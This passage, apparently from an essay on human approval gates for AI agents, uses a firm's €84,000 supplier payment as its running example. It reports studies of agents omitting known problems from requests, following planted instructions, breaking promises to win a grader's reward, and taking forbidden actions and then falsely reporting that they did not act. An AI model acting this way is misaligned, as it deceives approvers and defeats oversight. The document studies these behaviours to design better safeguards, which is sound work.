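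Basing approval on the order's value gives the best protection, because even the first payment then needs two approvers. A dishonest purchasing manager could get around this by splitting the order into five as well. The 30-day total would then catch the second payment, after €16,800 had already gone out. If the manager waited 31 days between payments, neither rule would catch any of them, so an annual total for the supplier is also needed. The gateway must group related invoices itself, because relying on the agent's grouping would let the agent influence how many approvers it faced.

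The budget holder follows the order from the first invoice to the last, while the head of accounts checks each payment afresh. Both cards show what the firm has paid on the order and what is still pending. Before sending the fifth payment, the gateway recalculates the total from the bank's records. Suppose someone in accounts has meanwhile paid a Halden invoice by hand, so the fifth payment would bring the total to €100,800. The gateway then holds the payment and returns it to both approvers for another review.

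These rules will also catch honest suppliers. If a chemicals company bills €6,000 every week, its 30-day total passes €20,000 with the fourth invoice, and every later invoice will need two approvers. To avoid this, two approvers could agree a plan for the quarter, with a total of €80,000, a single bank account and no invoice above €7,000. Invoices within the plan would need only one approver. This is narrower than the standing approvals that the supplier bans, because a person still looks at every invoice.

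None of these totals would stop the contractor from getting the customer records, so the gateway also labels the test server as soon as the agent copies the records to it. The request for a login then appears on the card as "give an outside contractor access to customer records". A leak could cost more than €20,000 and nobody could undo it, so the request needs two approvers, one of whom should be the engineer who approved the copy. The label stays until someone confirms that the copy is gone. If people forget to remove old copies, contractors with ordinary work on that server will keep needing two approvals.

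## Requests described so that approvers misjudge them

The gateway's card shows the approvers that €84,000 will go to Halden's account on file, and the running totals show what the firm has already paid on the order. Neither shows whether the firm owes the money. To judge that, the approvers need to know whether the centrifuge arrived and works, and the quickest way to check is usually to read the agent's explanation. If it misleads them, both can approve a bill the firm should have disputed, even though the payment made is exactly the one they saw.

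Suppose the centrifuge arrived with a cracked rotor and the warehouse manager complained to Halden by email. The agent has read the email, but writes only "Centrifuge delivered, invoice matches the order". Every word of that is true. The agent could have come to write it in four ways:

| Source | What happened | Did the agent know about the rotor? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | It thought the complaint was about a different Halden order | No |
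| Omission | It understood the complaint and left it out | Yes |
| Planted instruction | Text hidden in a document told it to ignore complaints | Yes, but it followed the planted text |
| Training for approval | In training, requests that mentioned a problem won fewer approvals and so scored lower | Yes |

The approvers would read the same sentence in all four cases, so the source matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Telling the agent to be candid, for example, can't help if the agent doesn't know about the rotor. The sources also overlap, since training for approval could cause an agent to leave things out.

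### Mistakes and omissions

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company gave it tasks. One participant asked for a pizza and then added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Another task was to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

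The models in these studies are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The way the errors appeared to people is still relevant, because guesses and mistakes looked just like facts in both tasks.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The company's safety report, as quoted by the blog thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

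The tests covered reports on work, not requests for approval. But an agent that doesn't mention a missing file in a report could also fail to mention a missing delivery note in a request. Omissions can get worse even while other behaviour improves. OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated coding tasks.

### Planted instructions and training for approval

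In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) measured how often planted instructions succeed on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kodathala and colleagues used to test approval cards. Across 68 tasks, the instructions succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time with Gemma-4 and 28.5 per cent with gpt-oss. Anyone can download and run these two models, and stronger commercial ones may resist better.

An agent that follows a planted instruction may not be hiding anything. Fayyazi and colleagues built a detector that reads a model's internal activity for signs that the model believes an action is unauthorised. It raised no alarm at first on AgentDojo, because the agents took instructions signed in the user's name as the user's own. An approver looking for signs of dishonesty would have found none either. After they recalibrated the detector on 29 other tasks and used it to intervene, the attack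 success rates fell to 5.7 and 17.5 per cent.

The evidence on training for approval is less direct. Developers often train a model by having a grader, usually a program, score its output. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that pursues only a high score behaves just like one that pursues its developers' goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

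The researchers tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, so the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded over training.

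None of these versions had gone through safety training, o3 is long out of date, and no human approver took part. The study therefore shows that training can produce this tendency, but not that current agents write their requests to win approval. But an approver is in a similar position to a grader, because the agent can finish its task only if the approver says yes.

A firm could also create this problem. For example, the laboratory supplier might try two versions of its agent's instructions and keep the one whose requests are approved more often. That version may make better requests, or it may leave out more complaints. The supplier should instead compare how many of each version's approved payments an accountant later finds to be correct.

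### Permission requested after the action

An agent can also mislead approvers about whether it has already acted. Fayyazi and colleagues gave four downloadable models simulated office tasks in pairs that differed in a single fact, such as whether the agent was allowed to stop a group of servers. After reading that fact, the models took the forbidden action in 2 to 13 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Some then asked for permission as if the action were still pending. When permission was denied, the typical false report was that the agent had not acted because of the denial.

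The researchers collected 1,081 runs in which an agent had seen the deciding fact and broken the rule anyway. The agent's final report was false in 70 per cent of the runs where it asked for permission late and 8 per cent of the others. Part of that gap comes from one model, Muse, which often asked late and gave false reports about 70 per cent of the time whether it had asked or not. After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

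Some older commercial models misled people before acting. In published customer-service tests of four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the models made 227 changes that broke the company's policy. In 26 per cent of these cases, the model first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted. It did not do this before any of the 667 changes that the policy allowed.

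An approval gate is supposed to stop an agent from acting first and requesting approval afterwards. It does this for payments, because the supplier's agent doesn't have the bank password. But the agent might use a login that an engineer left on a server to delete the old copy of the order database, and then ask for approval. If the approvers refuse, the records will show a request, a refusal and a report that nothing happened, even though the copy is already gone.

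Fayyazi and colleagues recommend that software, rather than the agent, ask for permission before the action runs. In their test, the detector checked every proposed action. The first time it raised an alarm, the software adjusted the model's internal activity and had the model try again. After any later alarm, the software sent the action to an approver. Across three models, the share of runs with a forbidden action and a false report about it fell from 9.6 to 1.1 per cent. The test used a simulated approver and included no agents trained to evade the detector. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which a firm that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have.

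### How often people notice

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when someone has turned their agent against them. The researchers compromised an agent and had each of 303 participants use it for three of nine realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant from a set of CVs. They then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

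Among people who saw one disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed something and 2.7 per cent could identify what was wrong. The share who noticed rose to 20 per cent with a reminder beside every answer and to 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted their work. The size of these gains is uncertain, partly because the article's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task also contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the warnings would make people suspicious of honest work.

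In the disclaimer group, people with technical expertise did slightly worse than others, at 6.8 per cent compared with 9.6 per cent. When the agent recommended a harmful software package, none of the experts noticed, compared with 8.1 per cent of the others. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and trust the process that produced it.

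Expertise helped participants fix a coding agent's mistakes in Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Thirty-six people completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

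The two studies may have reached different results because the defects were in the code, where a programmer can see them, while Li and colleagues had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or used. If so, the head of accounts should be good at spotting a wrong tax rate on an invoice but may be no better than anyone else at noticing that the agent left out an email.

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed, so an approver's confidence is little use as a sign that a request is safe. Nor had most of them skipped the work. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic checks, but often it could not have revealed the defect:

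| How far the checking got | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any further check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Running the example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it.

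### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several displays to help people judge an agent's work. In their second study, 12 people judged finished tasks from one of three summaries. They spotted 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a text that linked each statement to a screenshot, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

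The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that included the list of requirements, using 12 new participants. When people correctly rejected an answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy barely differed, at 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the log.

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers whether they used the log or the new display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because participants rejected fewer correct answers. Their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. But it would be a poor result for an approval gate if approvers checked requests faster, made just as many bad approvals, and were more confident in them.

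The green ticks beside the requirements may partly explain the confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own log, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. On the supplier's card, a tick beside "goods received" should therefore be based on the warehouse's records, not the agent's statement.

### Why one account misleads both approvers

If two approvers read the same explanation, neither can weigh a fact that the agent left out, such as a complaint, however carefully they read. The explanation also affects what they check. If it mentions the delivery and the order, both approvers will probably look up both, find that everything matches, and feel that they have checked. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study said of an agent's citations that "it will force us to think in the same way".

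A description that persuades one person is likely to persuade another. In that study, six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process seemed sensible. Two such people could approve the same bad request for the same reason, even if they worked in separate buildings.

Some problems are also hard for nearly everyone, as in the earlier example of obvious and subtle requests. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 75 per cent of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. If harmful requests were split evenly between those two levels of difficulty, 45 per cent would get past both approvers, compared with 34 per cent if the approvers' misses were independent. The correlation r between their misses would be about 0.46.

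These two tasks are the extremes, so a more typical mix would give a lower figure. But the participants could see the code, and approvers who have only the agent's account would probably make more of the same mistakes.

### Removing or labelling the explanation

The card that the agent can't write already keeps the agent's explanation collapsed, under a label saying that it may be false. Researchers have tested both measures, though not with pairs of approvers. Kodathala and colleagues found that removing the explanation protected a simulated approver who would otherwise have believed it. Li and colleagues studied reminders similar to the label, and 80 per cent of people who saw them still noticed nothing. Some participants took the reminders as a sign that the system was safe, and those who missed an attack often trusted the agent more afterwards.

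Removing the explanation is therefore the better choice for the two-approver tier, but it can make requests slower to review and harder to follow. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, participants found the most errors with the list of requirements but also took the longest, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for the other two summaries. Some participants felt lost without the order of events. The supplier's card can give approvers some of that context from its own records, such as the dates of the order, delivery and invoice.

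Removal also can't restore what the agent left out. To catch omissions, the gateway could search the firm's email and complaints records for the order number and list every match on the card. An attacker could still hide a complaint by altering the order number in it, and a common number might bring up too many messages. None of the studies tested such a search.

A firm can also tell the agent to be more open. OpenAI's added instructions reduced omissions in Codex. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a prompt that asks an agent for evidence before it writes its final report, which reduced false reports by 49 percentage points in one model but raised them by 25 in another. A firm should therefore test such an instruction on its own agent, and again whenever the model changes.

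### Giving approvers different evidence

The supplier already has the head of accounts compare the bank details with the contract while the budget holder checks that the equipment arrived. None of these studies tested two approvers with different evidence, so for AI agents this remedy is still a proposal. Dissanayake and colleagues' study offers some indirect support. Participants who produced evidence that exposed a defect recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Most failures came earlier, when people ran a check that couldn't have exposed the problem.

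Each approver should get a question whose answer would be different if the request were wrong. For example, "Has the warehouse accepted the centrifuge as working?" is a better question than "Did the centrifuge arrive?", because the answer to the second is yes even if the rotor is cracked. Someone who knows the work has to write these questions in advance for each kind of action, and the questions will cover only the problems that person thought of.

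The check also has to be easy. In Li and colleagues' study, interrupting alerts helped much more when people could verify the result quickly. For a web search, the share who noticed something rose from 10 per cent with the disclaimer to 50 per cent with the alert. For travel options, which took more work to compare, it rose only from 8 to 15 per cent. A direct link to the warehouse's acceptance record may help approvers more than another warning.

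Dividing the evidence between approvers leaves some facts unchecked if each assumes that the other has covered everything else. The card should tell each of them what the other is checking, without showing the result. Dividing the evidence also means that only one person checks each fact, so if the budget holder is wrong about the centrifuge, the other approver won't catch the error. For the largest payments, the supplier could have both approvers answer the most important question from separate sources, such as the warehouse's record and a phone call to the technician who tested the machine.

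### Having one approver argue for refusal

The firm could also assign one approver to find the best case against each request. This too is only a proposal, and the nearest evidence is weak. In Li and colleagues' study, participants who said they relied on their own judgment to question the agent noticed something 19.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.1 per cent for all participants. But those people chose to be sceptical, so the comparison can't show whether telling someone to be sceptical has the same effect.

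The main argument for assigned opposition is that it gives someone a reason to look for what a request leaves out. An approver who asks "Is this explanation reasonable?" will usually decide that it is, but one who has to answer "If this payment were a mistake, what would the mistake be?" might think of damaged goods and look through the complaints. The assignment also makes it easier to object to a senior colleague's request, because objecting is part of the job.

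An approver whose turn it is to object needs access to other records, because someone who sees only the agent's one-sentence description of a request can criticise only its wording. People may also start typing the same objection every time, and a colleague who objects because it is their turn is easier to dismiss than one who is really worried.

For each payment, the supplier could have the software pick one of the two approvers at random. Before voting, that person writes down the most likely way the request could be wrong, names a record that would show it, and checks that record. They then vote according to their own judgment. Requiring them to vote for refusal would block every payment, because one refusal is enough to stop it.

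The software should hide the written objection from the other approver until both have voted, so that the two votes stay independent. The other approver then can't benefit from a good objection, but this matters little. If the objection is right, its author will refuse the request, and any resubmission will include the reason for both approvers to read. If it is unfounded, seeing it would mostly have distracted the other approver. The supplier should also expect the role to cause some extra refusals of legitimate payments, and could first try it on a sample of them to see how many.

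### Inspecting the affected system

The most direct remedy is for someone to inspect what the request describes. In the pizza example, opening the shopping cart would have shown that it held two items, whatever the agent's log listed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could inspect and run the agent's code, and those who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on the repair, so this doesn't prove that longer inspection finds more defects, but five more minutes would be a short delay for an €84,000 payment.

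In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants could open any website to check the answers themselves, but still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. The supplier should therefore specify the required inspection in its rules, so that approvers don't have to decide whether a request looks suspicious enough to inspect. No study here compared pairs of approvers with and without a required inspection.

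The person inspecting must also check something the agent can't change. If the agent can mark deliveries as accepted in the accounts system, that record is only the agent's own claim. The budget holder should ask the warehouse manager or go and see the centrifuge. Before approving the deletion of the engineers' old copy of the order database, the engineer responsible should use a login the agent doesn't have to count the orders in the new database and restore a few from its backup.

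The firm should also check whether the agent has already carried out a request that approvers refused. A program that the agent cannot control can confirm that an old copy still exists after a refused deletion, or check the bank's list of transfers after a refused payment. If the copy is gone or the money has left, the firm should suspend the agent and start restoring the data or recalling the transfer, without relying on the agent's account of what happened.

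## Approval fatigue and rubber-stamping

A budget holder can walk to the warehouse and look at one centrifuge, but with a hundred requests waiting, the same person will probably inspect nothing, and the log will fill with approvals that nobody thought about. Approving without forming one's own judgment is called rubber-stamping. Approval fatigue is a common cause, but an approver who has seen only three requests all day may also rubber-stamp the fourth because a deadline is close or the requester is the finance director.

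### What a 93 per cent approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent.

Neither figure proves that people click without reading. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, and someone who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. A rate of 93 per cent could come from careful people who also refuse harmless requests they dislike, or from careless people who refuse now and then. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful and counting how many of those were approved.

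Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

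The testers had no code of their own to lose. People who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic was announcing an automated replacement for these prompts, so a poor result for manual approval suited it. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low. In Yan's experiment, people refused about 60 per cent of overreaching actions shown to them one by one, but supervising the assistant was their whole task. Anthropic's testers, like most approvers, were trying to get something else done.

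Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A user who rejects a plan may only want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone, but it does suggest that people engage more when they can see what a decision is about.

### Six causes

The causes of rubber-stamping are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

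A high **volume** of requests leaves approvers too little time to review each one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through all the requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

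**Habituation** can happen even when approvers have plenty of time, because after each harmless request they come to expect that the next one will be harmless too. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. In the survey, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent said they approved by default, while 48 per cent said they read requests carefully. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

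Bad requests are harder to catch when they are rare, even for people who are trying. Psychologists have measured this effect with visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, and report whether it is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes similar increases across many tasks, and notes that radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as beginners.

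The usual explanation is that people who don't expect a target demand more evidence before they report one, although they can still tell a target from a harmless item about as well as before. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention. A firm should change what approvers expect to see if expectations are the problem, but shorter sessions should help more if the problem is attention. Reading an approval card is different from scanning a picture, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But harmful requests may be far rarer than one in 100 at a real gate, and nothing in this research suggests that approvers would avoid the same problem.

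Time pressure can come from a single deadline. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had three hours to deliver some work and planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards. At the laboratory supplier, a payment that must be sent by five o'clock could have the same effect on an approver who has seen no other request that day.

Even attentive people can't properly review a request that doesn't show what the agent will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains without seeing its contents in the prompt.

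In 80 of the 105 reports, the action ran without anyone reviewing it, typically because the user had switched the prompts off. (Some reports belong to both groups.) Zhong and colleagues argue that too many uninformative prompts push people to switch them off. Public reports can't show how often approval fails or prove why people turned it off, but Anthropic's usage data are consistent with that argument, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Approvers at the supplier can't switch the gate off, but they can get much the same effect by approving every card as it arrives.

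An approver who refuses a request may have to explain the refusal, delay a colleague's work and deal with the resubmission. Approving usually causes the approver no trouble at the time. Refusing can also seem pointless. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route complied with the refusals.

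### A review budget

A firm can work out beforehand whether its approvers will have time to read. The human time needed in each hour is

agents × calls per hour × share gated × approvers × time per decision

Suppose a firm has 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, or 1,000 calls an hour in total. Each gated call needs two approvers, who take 33 seconds each. That was the median time with the best card in the study by Hossain and colleagues. The last two rows of the table use 20 minutes per approver instead, which is enough time to open a contract or phone the warehouse.

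| Share of calls gated | Requests per hour | Time per decision | Human time needed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 33 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 1% | 10 | 33 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 20 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

With 10 per cent gated, two approvers on duty would each spend 55 minutes of every hour on requests, which leaves almost no time for their own jobs. With 1 per cent gated, each would spend five and a half minutes an hour but still see 80 requests in an eight-hour day. Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 prompts, so even this lighter load may be too much for people who also have other work.

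The 33-second rows are also optimistic. The total depends on the average time, which is usually longer than the median because a few decisions take very long. The figure leaves out the time people need to return to their previous task, and it comes from sessions of only about 20 minutes.

The calculation is more useful when it starts from the time available for review. Suppose the laboratory supplier can spare four hours of approvers' time a day for its two-approver tier. If each approver needs 20 minutes, each request takes 40 minutes of human time and the tier can handle six requests a day. If the firm's rules send 15 requests a day to that tier, it has to find more qualified approvers, make more actions reversible, forbid some of them or slow the agent down. Otherwise the approvers will spend less time reading each request. The firm should repeat the calculation whenever it adds agents,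 because twice as many agents will need twice as much review time unless something else changes.

### Sending fewer requests

Requiring approval for more actions can let more dangerous ones through, at least in theory. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20 per cent. Software scored 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to this reviewer. 42 per cent of the dangerous actions went ahead when the software sent 64 per cent of all actions for review, compared with 57 per cent when it sent all of them.

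Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. Nobody has measured how quickly people actually tire when approving agents' actions, and if they tire more slowly than the simulation assumes, the best share is higher. The simulation is therefore a reason to look for the point where extra requests start to do harm, but a firm can't use it to locate that point.

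Some approval requests become unnecessary if the software can hold back an action's effects. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user responses per task with this system and 0.9 without it, and completed about as many tasks. A program approved every prompt, so the test shows that the system reduces interruptions but doesn't show whether it improves users' decisions. The approach works for files and perhaps for database changes, but it can't take back a payment or a password that the agent has already read.

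This design uses **grouped review**, in which the user looks at all the changes together at the end. In 11 further tasks, an ordinary-looking command secretly destroyed or altered files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes. A person could still have rejected them, but no person took part, so it is unclear how many people would have.

Waiting until the end means an early mistake can spoil everything that follows, and Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends grouping related actions into a logical unit of work. The supplier could collect the day's small invoices into one list for a single approver, with every payee and amount visible. It should leave out an "approve all" button, which would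 replace 30 careless approvals with one. Payments in the two-approver tier should stay separate, because each needs its own inspection.

**Rate limits** protect approvers from a flood of requests, which an attacker might cause deliberately. Turan simulated an attack that hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones, again using a formula in place of a human reviewer. When the software sent 88 per cent of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. When it sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

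Once an agent reaches its limit, the gateway should hold further requests and never approve them automatically. Each agent needs its own limit, because a hijacked agent could use up a shared one and block another agent's urgent security fix. Refusals need a limit too. Claude Code's automated reviewer hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and the supplier could suspend an agent at similar thresholds until someone finds out what it is trying to do. Even with limits, the compromised agent in Kodathala and colleagues' simulation often got a harmful request through.

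### Making refusal easier

Requiring written reasons only from staff who disagree with an algorithm can encourage rubber-stamping. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. Agreeing with it requires neither, so busy employees have a reason to agree. An approval gate should make approving take more work than refusing. To approve the €84,000 payment, the budget holder would have to name the record they checked and what it showed. A refusal would take effect at once, and the reason could follow later.

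Nobody has tested written reasons on people who approve AI agents' actions. Some evidence supports a related measure, having people commit to a view before they see the algorithm's. Green cites studies in which this improved algorithm-assisted decisions. The supplier could have the budget holder enter the amount the firm owes, taken from the order, before the card shows the amount the agent wants to pay. Approvers who must write reasons 80 times a day will probably end up writing "checked, fine", so written reasons should be required only in the two-approver tier.

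Making people wait is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to make people catch more rare targets, including a forced delay before answering and a display of the areas they hadn't yet looked at. A countdown on the "approve" button, or a requirement to scroll to the bottom of the card, would therefore probably annoy approvers and do little to help them catch bad requests. Becker and colleagues had more success by mixing known targets into the task, much as a firm can mix test requests into its queue.

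**Protected time** addresses both fatigue and deadlines. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. They base this on research in other settings and haven't tested it with people approving agents' actions. At the supplier, approvers could handle payments in two fixed half-hour sessions a day and take other requests between sessions only if they are urgent. Their managers would have to count this time as part of the job and give them less other work.

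**Removing penalties for refusal** is partly a matter of money. If late invoice fees come out of the budget holder's own department, the budget holder pays for every cautious refusal. The supplier could charge these fees to a central account instead. Mitchell and colleagues also advise against assigning approval to anyone who benefits from it, and against productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers indirect support from visual search, where it reports that rewards reduce misses of rare targets. But a bonus for each refusal would produce needless refusals, so removing penalties is safer.

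Feedback can also make people miss more rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened when people were told after every image whether they were right, apparently because nearly every message confirmed that nothing had been there. In a breast-screening task, people missed fewer targets when the feedback exaggerated their misses. The supplier should therefore tell approvers promptly about any harmful request they approved, without congratulating them on each harmless one. It shouldn't exaggerate their mistakes, because approvers who find out will stop believing the feedback.

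### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even with these remedies, some people think firms and governments rely too much on approval. Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Green argues that most research shows people can't do what these policies expect. They defer to the algorithm too often, and when they do override it, they often make the decision worse. Explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

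The second, more original part of the argument is that requiring oversight does harm if the oversight doesn't work, because the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to use. It also shifts blame to the people overseeing the system. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the human investigation, though the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators could have done better, but they hadn't chosen to use the system.

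The same thing could happen at the supplier. The directors may let an agent propose €84,000 payments only because two people must approve each one. If those two have 80 cards a day and 33 seconds for each, the directors have accepted a risk by relying on a check that hardly exists, and the head of accounts will take the blame when a payment goes wrong.

Part of the reply is that the head of accounts can check a payment by looking up the bank account number, whereas a judge second-guessing a prediction can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green's evidence therefore applies well to a command the approver can't read and less well to an invoice that can be checked against a contract. The argument about blame is harder to answer, because it holds even if approvers are fairly good at their job.

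Green would let agencies rely on human oversight, but only after they justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. A private firm has no electorate, but it can meet the other two requirements. Whoever wants to deploy the agent should have to show that approvers catch bad requests at the expected volume, and should be responsible for the result if the workload makes checking impossible. Green's argument therefore applies most strongly to approval gates that nobody has tested.

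### Replacing approvals with software

Others would hand most approvals to software, and Anthropic has done so in Claude Code. In its auto mode, a language model reviews actions that simple rules haven't already cleared. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders the actions it flags. In the March tests, the slower check reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent.

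Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers, and its performance didn't decline over a session. It stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. It missed 116, and the testers stopped only six of those, or about 5 per cent. Adding one of these distracted testers after the software would have raised the total blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. In an outside test, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models had resisted nearly all such attacks without auto mode, so the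 test is weak evidence of what auto mode added.

The main objection is that it is easy to do better than a distracted user. In March, auto mode let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Usually it detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up" a piece of work hadn't agreed to let it overwrite the work's history. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. In August, when auto mode's results were much better, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

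Hard limits avoid this kind of misjudgment. A rule that blocks any payment to an account not on file works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, whatever explanation comes with the request. Auto mode also has such rules, including a ban on sending secrets outside the firm, and administrators can add actions that it must refuse even when a user asks for them. But someone has to foresee each problem and write a precise rule for it. A rule would not reveal the cracked rotor in the centrifuge, for example, unless someone had recorded the damage where the software could find it.

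### Responsibility and misuse by one person

Defenders of approval can accept nearly all of this and still object that approval is meant to do more than catch mistakes. Auto mode mainly checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If a purchasing manager orders a payment to a friend's sham company, the payment is authorised and may look harmless, so even a very accurate check of this kind could let it through. A budget holder with no stake in the payment might question it, and that prospect could deter the manager from trying.

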